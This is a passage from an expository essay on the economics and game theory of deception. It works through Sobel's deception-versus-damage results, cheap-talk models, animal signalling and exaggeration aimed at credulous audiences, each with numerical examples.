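The other way to guarantee harm is to keep the broader definition of deception and restrict the target's preferences. Sobel calls preferences *state-specific* if each state has its own right action, which has a positive payoff in that state, and every other action has a payoff of zero. For example, a patient has one of three diseases, A, B or C, and each of three drugs cures a different one and does nothing for the others. The cures can differ in value.

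The patient chooses the drug with the highest product of probability and value. A deceptive message either lowers the odds of the true disease against each of the others or leaves them unchanged. So if the patient still chooses the right drug after m, they would also have chosen it after n. This is the first half of Proposition 6, that with state-specific preferences the target would have done at least as well after n as after m.

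The inequality is again weak, because a small deception may leave the patient choosing the same drug, and a patient who already intended to take the wrong drug loses nothing more by being deceived. A patient who is indifferent between two drugs might take either, which causes a technical problem. Sobel deals with this by comparing the best outcomes that the patient's best choices allow.

The second half of the proposition is that, for any message that isn't deceptive, one can find values for the cures so that the patient takes the right drug after that message and a wrong one after every other message. Together, the two halves show that deception and damage coincide for state-specific preferences only when all patients with such preferences are considered together. For an individual patient, they may not coincide.

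Suppose the true disease is A, and the probabilities of A, B and C are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) after message n and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) after message m. Message m lowers the probability of A, but it isn't deceptive by the ratio test because it lowers the probability of B by a larger proportion. It still harms a patient who values all three cures equally, because he takes the right drug after n but the drug for C after m. A patient who values curing B twice as much as curing A, and curing C hardly at all, takes the drug for B after n, which doesn't help him. After m he takes the drug for A and recovers. The definition excludes m because some patients would gain from it.

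The farmer's preferences are not state-specific, since grazing sheep pays something in every state but isn't the best action when there is water or oil. The example also works without a heavy loss from drilling. Suppose drilling pays 2 if there is oil and 0 otherwise, and the sheep still pay 1. After "something there", drilling is worth 1.2 on average, so he drills and gets 0. After "inconclusive", it is worth 0.9, so he keeps the sheep and gets 1. A safe option that pays more than a mistake is enough to break the guarantee. Most people deciding whether to buy something, sign a contract or have an operation have such an option, so Proposition 6 doesn't cover most of these decisions.

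### Believed lies and shared interests

Neither result so far involves lying, which Sobel introduces by considering a credulous target. This target rules out every possibility that a message's accepted meaning excludes and keeps the relative odds of the rest, so a lie makes him assign zero probability to the truth. Sobel shows in Proposition 8 that if the target is credulous and every lie is influentially deceptive, every lie damages him.

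Every lie to a credulous target is strongly deceptive, which satisfies half of that condition. Sobel assumes a language with a phrase for every set of states, so the sender could always have told the whole truth, and the target would have believed it. The other half is that the lie must change the target's action. A credulous diner who would have ordered the fish anyway loses nothing when the waiter falsely tells him it is today's catch.

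A lie can harm the target less than a true but incomplete statement, when both are measured against the whole truth. Suppose the surveyor may lie, the farmer believes whatever she says, and his field has water. If she tells him there is water, he sinks a well and gets 3. If she tells him only that there is water or oil, which is true, he puts the probability of oil at 0.6, drills and loses 10. If she lies and says there is nothing there, he grazes sheep and gets 1. Compared with the whole truth, the lie leaves him 2 worse off and the half-truth leaves him 13 worse off.

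Equilibrium messages never damage the target when the sender's payoff always equals his (Proposition 9). In equilibrium, the sender knows how the target will respond to each message, and she sends the one that gives her the highest payoff. Since her payoff is also his, no other message would have left him better off, which completes the proof. She may still send a message that counts as deceptive, but it doesn't lower his payoff.

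If the surveyor with the two-box form were the farmer's business partner, she could do better than she did for a flat fee. In one equilibrium, she ticks "something there" for oil and "inconclusive" for water or an empty field. If she ticks "something there", the farmer drills. If she ticks "inconclusive", his probability for water is 0.32 / 0.52, or about 0.62, so he sinks a well. He gets 10 when there is oil, 3 when there is water and 0 when the field is empty. In an empty field he would rather have grazed sheep, but ticking "something there" would only have made him drill.

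The guarantee fails if she misjudges how he reads the form. If he hasn't noticed that partners tick the boxes differently from other surveyors, he grazes sheep after "inconclusive" and misses the water. Proposition 9 also doesn't imply that people with shared interests will communicate well. In another equilibrium, she ticks boxes at random and he grazes sheep regardless. No message damages him, because none has any effect, but he averages 1 when he could have averaged 0.48 × 10 + 0.32 × 3 = 5.76. Once interests diverge even slightly, a sender can damage the target in equilibrium, sometimes without deceiving him.

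### Matching the definition to the decision

Propositions 6 and 7 each take a notion of being further from the truth and identify the preferences for which this harms the target. In his 2023 talk, Sobel extends this approach to a range of notions. He compares messages by their effect on a family of possible targets. Message m is more damaging than n *relative to the family* if no target in it does better after m than after n and at least one does worse. This definition also fixes a problem with the converse of Proposition 7. In the paper, that converse concerns messages that damage the target whatever his preferences, but no message can damage a target who doesn't care which action he takes.

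The simplest case is a decision to accept or reject a proposal. Rejecting gives the target a payoff of zero. Accepting gains him W in acceptable states and loses him L in the others. He accepts when the total probability he assigns to the acceptable states is at least L / (W + L). His decision depends only on that total, so for this kind of decision a message is more deceptive if it lowers the total when the true state is acceptable, or raises it when the true state is not.

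To see why this means harm, suppose many targets with different stakes, and so different thresholds for accepting, are considering a bad proposal. One message leads them to believe it is good with probability 0.45, and another with probability 0.60. Targets with thresholds between 0.45 and 0.60 accept only after the second message, and they all lose by accepting. The other targets decide the same way after either message, so nobody gains.

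Those are the farmer's probabilities for oil. Suppose the field really contains water and he only has to decide whether to drill. Then "something there" is the deceptive message, whereas under the 2019 paper's definition it was "inconclusive". His beliefs are the same under both definitions, but water and an empty field are equally bad for this decision, so a message that makes him mistake one for the other does him no harm.

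The table gives five of the pairs, with Sobel's names for them.

| Decision | The target's payoff | What makes a message more deceptive | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept or reject | Gains W or loses L if he accepts, 0 if he rejects | It moves the probability of the acceptable states the wrong way | Binary-action |
| Pick one of several actions | A positive amount for the right action, 0 for the rest | It worsens the odds of the truth against at least one other state and improves them against none | Proportional |
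| Choose how much | More is worth having in higher states, with diminishing returns | When the truth is the lowest state he thinks possible, it shifts probability upwards | Monotone |
| Divide a fixed stake among the states | The logarithm of the share on the true state | It lowers the probability of the truth | Kullback–Leibler |
| Any decision | Anything | It moves beliefs directly away from certainty of the truth | Strong |

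The paper calls "proportional" deception simply deception. The Kullback–Leibler version is named after a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, but a message meets its definition if it makes the true state less probable. A target with the logarithmic payoff does best to divide his stake in proportion to his probabilities, so he loses whenever the share he puts on the true state falls. The entry for monotone deception omits two other cases. If the true state is the highest the target thinks possible, the harmful shift is downwards. If it lies between the lowest and highest, monotone deception requires strong deception.

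The more varied the family of targets, the fewer messages are certain to do harm. Every strongly deceptive message is also proportionally deceptive, and every proportionally deceptive message lowers the probability of the truth, but neither holds in reverse. Sobel compares this with the way economists rank lotteries. If they assume only that people like more money, they can show that some lotteries are better than others for everyone, but there are many pairs they can't rank. They can rank more pairs if they also assume that people dislike risk.

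Another of his pairs uses *constrained* deception, which falls between strong and proportional deception. It requires a message to lower the target's probability for the true state without lowering it for any wrong state. The matching targets can bet on any of the states or take a sure payment. "Inconclusive" helped the farmer because it lowered his probability for oil, a wrong state he was about to bet on, and so sent him back to the safe option. Constrained deception excludes such messages, so it is again guaranteed to harm these targets.

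Sobel proposes matching the definition to the consumer's decision: binary-action deception for whether to buy, proportional deception for which product to buy, and monotone deception for how much to buy. He describes strong deception as the conservative choice. His examples come mainly from cases brought by regulators. Volkswagen advertised diesel cars as environmentally friendly after fitting them with devices that defeated government emissions tests. Customers were deciding whether to buy one. Machinima paid YouTube video makers to include footage from the Xbox console and asked them not to reveal the payments. There was no evidence that their reviews were false, but viewers deciding which console to buy took the reviews for independent opinions.

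The makers of POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice, claimed that it could prevent heart disease and prostate cancer, on evidence that the FTC considered inadequate. The harm to customers was that they bought too much. If the juice has no health benefit, the true state is the lowest one a customer thinks possible. Any exaggeration is then deceptive in the monotone sense as long as the company could have exaggerated less, even though the milder claim would also have been false.

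The 2023 slides state these results without proofs, and Sobel says their application to regulation is only suggested. The abstract of Sobel's later talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), describes the same programme, with a class of preferences for each definition of deception.

The approach would suit a regulator who knows what kind of decision consumers face but not what each of them has at stake. But a single advertisement may reach people who are deciding whether to buy, which brand to buy and how much. Only a message that is deceptive in all the relevant senses is then certain to help nobody, and when there are many states, few messages besides strongly deceptive ones may qualify. This may matter less than it seems in consumer cases, because the seller could often have told the whole truth and been believed. Volkswagen's customers would hardly have doubted an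 admission that the cars cheated on emissions tests. Compared with such an admission, any message that left them in doubt was strongly deceptive, and it harmed every customer who would have chosen differently if they had known.

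## Why do targets keep heeding signals that sometimes deceive them?

A target who expects a sender to deceive him now and then can protect himself by ignoring her. But he would also lose the accurate information she provides the rest of the time, which may be worth more to him than the protection. How much accurate information he gets depends on how far her interests differ from his, and in one standard model of cheap talk we can calculate the amount exactly.

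### An adviser with a small bias

The model is the one behind Sobel's example of the adviser on commission and her client. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such an adviser can convey in equilibrium. In a well-known example from their paper, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the client does best to invest exactly that amount. The adviser knows the number, and she would like him to exceed it by a fixed amount, her *bias*. Each of them loses the square of the distance between what he invests and what they would like him to invest. With a bias of 0.1,

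client's loss = (investment − state)²

adviser's loss = (investment − state − 0.1)²

Exact reports can't be part of an equilibrium. If he believed the adviser's report, she would add 0.1 to the true number. If he allowed for this by subtracting 0.1, she would add 0.2, and so on.

Vague ones can. Suppose she says only whether the state is below or above some boundary t. After "low" the client invests the middle of the lower range, t/2, and after "high" the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. When the state is exactly at the boundary, she must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise she would want to use a different boundary. The investment she wants there, t + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two he might make:

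t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = ¼ + t/2

So t is 0.3, and the client invests 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". "Low" is the more precise message, and it also goes against the adviser's interest.

She can't convey more than this. By the same calculation, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the states only cover a width of 1. With a bias of ¼ or more, there isn't room for two ranges either, and she can convey nothing.

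Within a range of width w, the client's average loss is w²/12, so his overall average loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. If he ignored her, he would always invest 0.5 and his average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If he knew the state, he would lose nothing. Listening to the biased adviser therefore cuts his average loss by more than 60%.

If the bias falls to 0.05, three ranges fit and his average loss drops to about 0.016. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, the target always does better when his preferences and the sender's become more alike, provided they use the equilibrium with the most ranges. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one. The result itself stands.)

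The vagueness also hurts the adviser. Her average loss is the client's plus the square of her bias, or about 0.041. If the client knew the state, her loss would be only 0.01. She would therefore gladly give up the ability to shade the truth before she learns the state, but once she knows the state she would rather use that ability.

### Harm near the boundary

Suppose the state is 0.35. The adviser says "high", so the client invests 0.65 and loses 0.30² = 0.09. If she had said "low", he would have invested 0.15 and lost only 0.20² = 0.04. In every state between 0.3 and 0.4, the client would lose less after "low", but the adviser benefits more from saying "high", so she damages him in Sobel's sense.

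Yet she doesn't deceive him by Sobel's definition, which compares a message only with alternatives that leave the truth possible. "Low" would rule out the true state, because the client would be certain that the state was below 0.3. "High" leaves the true state possible. It needn't be a lie either, since she can phrase it as "the state is above 0.3", which is true.

States between 0.3 and 0.4 come up one time in ten. If the adviser said "low" in all of them and the client responded as before, his average loss would fall by 0.005, from about 0.031 to 0.026. So most of his loss compared with the truth comes from the other states, where she already sends whichever of her two messages is better for him.

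Whether the adviser deceives the client in this equilibrium depends on how he would interpret messages she never sends. Sobel describes a version in which the client would take an unused message to mean that the state is 0, and would invest nothing. When the state is 0, the adviser would like him to invest 0.1. She says "low" because she prefers the 0.15 he then invests to the 0 he would invest after the unused message. Saying "low" is strongly deceptive in this version, and it lowers his payoff by 0.15² = 0.0225. If he would instead read the unused message as another way of saying "low", the adviser would behave the same way without deceiving him. The client's average payoff is the same in both versions, so he can't judge how well he is doing by whether the adviser deceives him.

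### Skyrms's game and Martínez's reply

The biased adviser is vague because nobody would believe her if she were precise. In a game in Skyrms's *Signals*, by contrast, the target could rely on a more precise signal and would benefit from it, but the sender does better by withholding it. The game has three equally likely states and three acts. Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* reproduces the payoffs, with the sender's first and the target's second.

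| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In the equilibrium that Skyrms discusses, the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. After the first signal, the target can take Act 3 for a certain payoff of 8, or guess between Acts 1 and 2 for an average of 5. The target takes Act 3, which gives the sender 10. After the second signal, the target takes Act 2, and both get 10.

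Skyrms calls the pooled signal deceptive. When the sender uses it in state 1, it raises the target's probability for state 2, which is false, from ⅓ to ½. The sender gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if the target had known the state, and the target gets 8 instead of 10.

But the pooled signal also raises the target's probability for state 1, the true state, from ⅓ to ½, because it only rules out state 3. Skyrms has also argued, against Kant, that a sender could deceive with every signal she sends. Fallis, in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), replies that such signals don't mislead the target and only leave him less well informed than he could have been. Under Sobel's definition, whether the pooled signal deceives or damages the target depends on which other signals the sender has. If she has only one other signal, pooling does neither in state 1, because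 the other signal would have led him to take Act 2 and get 0. If she also has a third signal that he would take to mean "state 1", pooling both deceives him and reduces his payoff by 2.

Martínez has a different objection. He treats the sender as an encoder and the target as a decoder, who together build a channel from states to acts. For each of them, the channel performs badly to the extent that their own payoff falls short of the best possible. He thinks we should judge the channel as a whole, because neither party cares about an individual signal except as part of it.

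In another equilibrium of the game, the best one for the target, the sender uses one signal for state 1 and another for states 2 and 3. The target responds with Act 1 or Act 2 and always gets a payoff of 10. The sender would prefer Act 3 in states 1 and 2, but the target never takes it, so she gets only 2. Martínez calculates that both equilibria transmit the same amount of information from states to acts, 0.92 bits. The target therefore does worse when the sender pools states 1 and 2 because of which information he gets, not how much. He learns whether state 3 holds, but he would gain more from learning whether state 1 holds.

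Martínez says that either the sender manipulates the target in her favourite equilibrium and the target manipulates her in his, by refusing to take Act 3, or neither manipulates the other.

He also constructs a compromise halfway between the two. In state 1, the sender reveals the state 30% of the time and sends a vague signal 70% of the time. In state 2, she sends the vague signal 30% of the time and the signal she always uses for state 3 the other 70%. The target takes Act 3 after the vague signal. A team that wanted to serve both parties might well choose this channel. But when the sender uses the vague signal in state 2, the probability the target assigns to the true state falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and the sender gets 10 instead of 2. The compromise is therefore deceptive under Skyrms's definition.

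| Arrangement | Target's average | Sender's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence (the target always takes Act 2) | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Sender pools states 1 and 2 | 8.67 | 10.00 |
| Halfway compromise | 9.33 | 7.33 |
| Sender separates state 1 from states 2 and 3 | 10.00 | 4.67 |

Fallis and Lewis's test, based on whether a signal makes the target's beliefs less accurate overall, gives an even odder result. By this test, the pooled signal is not deceptive, although it is worse for the target on average, while the vague signal of the compromise is deceptive when the sender uses it in state 2. Under Sobel's definition, the compromise also involves deception, but in state 1, where the sender could have revealed the truth. In both states, the vague signal leaves the target with 8 when another signal would have given him 10.

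Martínez's example is a good reason not to infer exploitation from a single misleading signal. It is weaker evidence about how senders and targets behave, because the compromise isn't an equilibrium. In state 2 the sender would always want to send the vague signal, and Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium reaches any point on the line between the two extremes. Even if we call the pooled signal cooperation, it leaves the target 1.33 below the truth benchmark, though 2 above silence.

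In *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, Zack Davis grants that senders and targets want different things from a shared code, but he thinks we can still distinguish a code that reflects what matters for the target's decision from one designed to control what the target does. His example is a public health agency that advises people against buying face masks during a shortage, because doctors need them more. Judged only by which actions follow from which states, the agency may be doing well, but people who want to know how to avoid infection would call its advice dishonest.

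In a comment on the essay, a reader objects that such an agency loses credibility and therefore some influence over how people respond to its next announcement. Another comment describes deceivers as parasites on a network of mostly honest senders. Listeners can accept being misled, trust everyone less, or make the effort to find out who the deceivers are. A game with one sender and one target leaves out the possibility that the target's trust in one sender may depend on what he has learned from others.

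### When responding has to pay

In evolutionary models, animals inherit a tendency to respond to a signal rather than deciding whether to trust it. The tendency spreads if animals that have it leave more offspring on average than those that don't, and dies out if they leave fewer. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, describe how communication can then collapse altogether, because receivers don't benefit from responding when deception is common, and signallers don't benefit from signalling when nobody responds.

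*Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* criticizes some early theorists for treating the target as passive when they described animal signals mainly as a way for one animal to manipulate another. We should expect natural selection to produce "sales resistance" to misinformation. Targets can also insist on signals that benefit them. For example, in many species a male has to sing or call before a female will consider mating with him, even though his calls may attract predators.

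Targets may still respond to signals that are sometimes deceptive. Suppose that an animal loses one meal by fleeing from an alarm call, and loses the equivalent of 50 meals, on average, by ignoring a genuine one. If p is the share of calls that are genuine, the animal should flee whenever 50p is greater than 1, which is true even if only 3% of calls are genuine. It would lose a meal to each of the other 97%, but it would lose more overall by ignoring every call.

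### Partly honest signals

For a long time, the main explanation for honest signalling between animals with conflicting interests was that the signal is too great a burden for dishonest senders, which is also the usual explanation for the peacock's tail. But according to Scientific American, the biologist Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues found in 1997 that, for honesty to be stable, even honest signals may have to be so burdensome that both parties would be better off if the signal had never evolved.

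Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, propose an alternative in which signals are only partly honest and needn't reduce the signaller's payoff much. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three males in ten are healthy and the rest are sick. A female gains 1 by mating with a healthy male, loses 1 by mating with a sick one, and gets 0 if she declines. Any male gains 1 by mating. A courtship display lowers a healthy male's payoff by 0.1 and a sick male's by 0.2.

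If every female accepted every male that displayed, a sick male would gain 0.8 by displaying, so all the sick males would do it. They would stay honest only if the display took at least 1 off a sick male's payoff.

Now suppose that all healthy males and three in seven sick males display. Out of 100 males, 30 healthy ones and 30 sick ones display, so a female does equally well by accepting or declining a male that displays. Suppose also that females accept one display in five. A sick male that displays gains 0.2 on average and loses 0.2, so he does equally well whether he displays or not. A healthy male gains 0.2 and loses only 0.1, so he displays.

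If more sick males start to display, females that decline do better and become more common. Once females accept fewer than one display in five, displaying no longer benefits sick males, and fewer of them do it. If too few sick males display, the same process works in reverse.

The display is informative, since it raises the probability that a male is healthy from 0.3 to 0.5, and its absence lowers the probability to 0. But the females gain nothing from it. Their average payoff is 0, the same as if they declined every male and 0.3 less than if every male were honest. The payoffs and the fraction 3/7 are the same as for the seller who could commit to a reporting rule, and the target again ends up exactly at the silence benchmark. A response can therefore survive without benefiting the target on average, as long as it does no worse than ignoring the signal.

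Bergstrom and his coauthors consider this kind of equilibrium at least as plausible as traditional costly signalling, and computer simulations support them. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) simulated the evolution of both kinds of signalling in the Sir Philip Sidney game, a standard model in which one animal may signal that it needs a resource and another decides whether to give it up. Where both kinds were possible, evolution was far more likely to produce partly honest signals than the fully honest ones of costly signalling.

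Wagner reaches a similar conclusion in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* about Michael Spence's model of education as a signal of ability. Under the adjustment processes Wagner studied, equilibria in which education fully reveals a worker's ability are unlikely to emerge, while mixed equilibria, in which education is only partly informative, are important. All these results come from models. They make it likely that some deception will persist where interests conflict, but they don't establish how much occurs in any particular species.

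### A response that pays elsewhere

In the cases so far, the target responds to a sender, or a kind of sender, that is honest at least some of the time. A target can also keep responding to a kind of sender that always deceives him, as long as the same response serves him well with other kinds of sender.

In the firefly example from *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a patch of forest holds a mate with probability ⅓ and a predator with probability ⅙. Suppose a male's payoff is 3 for mating, −3 for being eaten, and 0 for a wasted trip. If he responds to every flash, his average payoff per patch is ⅓ × 3 − ⅙ × 3 = 0.5. If he ignores them all, it is 0. So natural selection favours males that respond, even though meeting a predator only harms them.

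If the predators did not flash, the males' average payoff would be 1. The mimicry therefore halves what males gain from responding to mating signals. With these payoffs, males will keep responding until predators' flashes are as common as those of mates. Beyond that point, males do better to ignore flashes, and the honest females lose their mates as well.

This is consistent with the result that an informed target does no worse than if nobody signaled. If nobody flashed, the males would avoid the predators but also lose their mates. They gain from mating signals as a whole, but they would gain more if only the predators stopped flashing. A target can therefore steadily lose to one group of senders, even when he responds as well as he can to all of them together.

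The biologist James Lloyd investigated a real case in which predators lure male fireflies by imitating the signals of females of their species, and *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) discusses it at length. A male that stopped responding to those signals would be safe from the predators, but he would leave no offspring.

In earlier work, Fallis and Lewis denied that such a predator deceives the male at equilibrium. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they now call mimicry a prototypical example of animal deception and propose a new account of what a signal means to explain how it misleads the target. This view is closer to ordinary usage, and it brings the definition of deception in line with the harm that the predator does.

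Some deceptions harm the target much more than others. *Deception as Mimicry* cites harmless snakes with the coloured rings of venomous coral snakes, and flowers that attract pollinators by resembling flowers that offer a reward. A hawk that avoids a harmless snake misses a meal, and an insect that visits an empty flower wastes a little time. The hawk may do well to avoid every snake with those markings, even where most are harmless, because a real coral snake could kill it. But the male firefly risks his life each time he heeds a signal, so heeding signals benefits him only if he makes far fewer mistakes for every success.

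The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of the Kalahari Desert, deceives other species with a signal that it also uses honestly. According to a TED-Ed video, drongos call when they sense a threat, and meerkats and birds called pied babblers run for cover. When these animals have caught something, the drongo may give a false alarm and steal the food they leave behind. The trick works about half the time and gets drongos much of their food.

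This suggests that the deceived animals lose a substantial amount of food, but it doesn't show that they would be better off ignoring drongos. A success rate of one half measures how well the drongo does with its false alarms. To work out the effect on meerkats, we would also need to know how many of the drongo's calls are genuine, how often a genuine call saves a meerkat, and how much a lost catch matters. If the warnings save enough lives, meerkats gain by responding to drongos, even though they would gain more if drongos were always honest.

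### Dealing with the same sender again

A meerkat can't make a drongo promise to be honest, but people who deal with each other repeatedly can reward honesty and punish lies. This can keep their signals more truthful than they would be in a single encounter.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study a seller who meets the same customer repeatedly, with a new product each time. Suppose two in three products are bad. The customer gets 1 for buying a good product or declining a bad one, and 0 otherwise. The seller gets 1 for each sale. If they met only once, she would call every product good, and he would ignore her and buy nothing. He would average ⅔ and she would get 0. If she told the truth and he believed her, he would get 1 every time and she would average ⅓, so both would be better off.

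Repetition makes this possible if the customer discovers the quality of each product afterwards. He can believe the seller until she lies and ignore her from then on. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare this to the saying "fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me". The seller gains 1 today by lying about a bad product but loses an average of ⅓ on every later occasion. If she values each occasion at least ¾ as much as the one before it, she has no reason to lie.

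But the threat isn't very convincing. Once she has lied, carrying it out would hurt them both, and they would do better if he forgave her and they started again. If she expects him to forgive her, she has no reason to be honest. The paper compares this to a parent who threatens never again to believe a child who has lied.

Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for arrangements that the two parties would not both want to abandon, even after a lie. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, such arrangements can't give the target the full benefit of the truth, or get arbitrarily close to it, however patient both parties are. In the seller's case, the customer's average must stay below ⅚, or another arrangement would be better for both.

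The limit comes from how the customer is willing to punish the seller. Suppose that after a lie the seller goes back to telling the truth, but the customer buys only half of the products she calls good. He then averages ⅚. If he was getting less than that before she lied, he is willing to punish her this way. She can't get more than ½ during the punishment, even by calling everything good. So if she was getting more than ½ before, she had no reason to lie.

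To give her that much, the customer has to buy some products that he would refuse if he used the truth entirely to his own advantage. She can always tell the truth while he knowingly buys a little over a quarter of the products she admits are bad. Or she can call that share of the bad products good, while he acts as if he believes her. The purchases and average payoffs are the same in both cases. In the second case, he knows she sometimes lies but goes along with it because he still averages more than the ⅔ he would get by ignoring her.

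The biased adviser and her client can also do better by compromising. If she told him the exact state every time and he invested 0.04 more than is best for him, he would lose 0.0016 each time, compared with about 0.031 on average in the one-off game, and she would lose 0.0036 instead of 0.041. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that compromises that slightly favour the target can survive renegotiation in games of this kind.

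The target can do better still if he can punish the sender without hurting himself. In an example from the paper, he has two actions in each state that are equally good for him, but one is very bad for the sender. He can threaten to take that action, and since he gains nothing by forgiving her, full honesty becomes possible again.

All of this requires the target to learn the truth often enough to recognise a lie. The paper assumes that each party can see afterwards exactly how the other behaved, but argues that its results would essentially hold if the parties saw only the state, the message and the action. A client who never finds out how much he should have invested can't punish his adviser for misleading him. A client who consults her only once can't punish her either, and the most he can hope to learn from her is whether the state is above 0.3.

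## How much do people lose when they take false messages at face value?

The credulous buyer in the product example averaged −0.40 because every seller lied and he believed all of them. Few markets are that bad. Losses depend on how many targets believe the senders and on how far the senders exaggerate, which itself depends partly on how many targets believe them.

### Exaggeration that fools nobody

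Most liars pay something for lying. A taxpayer risks a fine, a manager has to spend time falsifying the accounts, and many people simply dislike doing it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to the model of the biased adviser and her client. The client still loses the square of the distance between his investment and the state. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser now loses

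(investment − state − 0.1)² + k × (claim − state)²

where k measures how costly she finds lying. If k is zero, her claims are cheap talk.

Suppose k is 0.25. The adviser would like the client to think the state is slightly higher than it is. Each small increase in his estimate is worth 2 × 0.1 times that increase to her. To achieve it she has to make a bigger claim, and each small increase in her claim costs her 2k times the exaggeration she has already reached. In equilibrium the two balance. If the lowest state is reported truthfully, Kartik's solution for the exaggeration is

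claim − state = 0.4 × (1 − e^(−2.5 × claim))

When the state is 0.30, she claims 0.61. The client knows the formula, works backwards and invests 0.30. If she truthfully claimed 0.30, he would apply the same formula, conclude that the state was 0.09 and invest far too little. So she has to tell a large lie, which harms her, for him to understand her correctly.

This can't continue into the highest states, because no claim can exceed 1. In every state above about 0.62, she claims 1 and the client invests 0.81. Kartik proves that some such bunching is unavoidable, however high the cost of lying. But the client's average loss is only about 0.0045, compared with 0.031 with cheap talk. He would lose more, 0.01, if he let her choose the investment. The adviser loses about 0.033 on average, and more than half of that is the cost of lying.

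Here, nearly everything the sender tells the receiver is false by its accepted meaning, but the receiver would gain very little if it were all true. The number of false statements is therefore a poor guide to harm. The glowing reference letters in the opening section are another example.

### Adding people who believe the claims

Kartik notes that credulous clients can restrain an adviser much as a cost of lying does, because if she exaggerates too much, they will invest more than even she wants.

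*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies this with no upper limit on the state, which suits a forecast of a share price. In one version, an analyst addresses a whole market and cares about the average response. Suppose 20% of investors are credulous and invest whatever amount she claims is right, while the others decode her claim and invest the correct amount. She wants the average investment to be 0.1 above the correct amount. Since only a fifth of investors respond to the exaggeration, she has to overstate by 0.5.

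In general the exaggeration is her bias divided by the credulous share. With a bias of 0.1, this gives the following losses.

| Credulous share | Exaggeration | Loss to each credulous investor | Loss averaged over all investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each credulous investor loses more when there are fewer of them. If half of them learn to discount the analyst's claims, those who learn are safe, but the analyst doubles her exaggeration. Each of the rest then loses four times as much, so the total loss doubles. I doubt this holds when very few believers remain, since even trusting people reject absurd claims. The paper allows for credulous investors who apply a fixed discount, but the extreme figures still depend on these investors following a claim however exaggerated it is.

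Whether credulous people would be better off hearing nothing depends on how uncertain they were to begin with. If the state has a standard deviation of 0.3, an investor with no information would invest the average amount and lose 0.09. A credulous investor who loses 0.04 has therefore gained from listening to the analyst, while one who loses 0.25 would have done better to ignore her.

All the losses fall on the credulous investors, who believe the analyst's claims. The informed investors do better than they would if everyone were informed. In that case, exaggerating would not itself hurt the analyst, so she could convey only rough ranges. When some investors are credulous, exaggerating further would hurt her, which makes her claims precise enough for informed investors to decode. The analyst also gets exactly the average investment she wants.

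The case for regulation depends on whether some investors are credulous. Kartik and colleagues discuss rules that separate a bank's research from its investment-banking business, so that analysts have less reason to praise the bank's clients. If all investors were informed, the bank would want this separation, since bias would only make its research less useful. When some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from misleading them and may not separate the two voluntarily. Requiring the separation would protect credulous investors without making informed investors worse off.

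When the state has an upper limit, credulity still leads senders to exaggerate, and *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) finds that the resulting decisions are too high on average. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) adds senders who always tell the truth. An informed target may then respond less to a bolder claim than to a milder one. This makes sense if dishonest senders concentrate on the boldest claims, because a milder claim is then more likely to come from an honest sender.

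Seeing through a false message doesn't always protect people from loss. An investor can ignore a bad recommendation, but a voter who sees through a misleading message still gets the same government as everyone else. *Rational and boundedly rational behavior in sender receiver games* (Landi and Colucci, 2006) models targets who choose by majority vote. Every pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) is consistent with a successful attempt to mislead them. Landi and Colucci relate this result to the message Osama bin Laden released just before the 2004 US presidential election.

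### Fooling a careful target

In these models, only people who take messages literally end up with wrong beliefs about the state, apart from the rough ranges at the top. But a target who reasons well can also fall for a lie if he rarely meets liars.

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) studies messages about what the sender intends to do. Its main example is the 1944 invasion of France, when the Allies feigned an attack on Calais and landed in Normandy. The game is a version of matching pennies in which the attacker wants to go where the defender isn't. If both sides are known to be fully strategic, the defender ignores any announcement. Crawford lets each side be either strategic or one of several simpler types, such as attackers who tell the truth and defenders who believe what they hear.

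An example with invented numbers shows how a strategic defender can be fooled. An attacker can go north or south. If the defender guards the wrong place, he loses 2 when the attack is in the north and 1 when it is in the south, and the attacker gains the same amount. Of every 100 attackers, 90 announce their real destination, half of them north and half south. The other 10 are strategic and announce "south" but go north.

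After hearing "south", the defender knows that 45 such announcements are honest and 10 are false. If he guards the south, he loses 20 in total to the 10 liars. If he guards the north, he loses 45 in total to the 45 honest attackers. So he guards the south, and every strategic attacker fools him.

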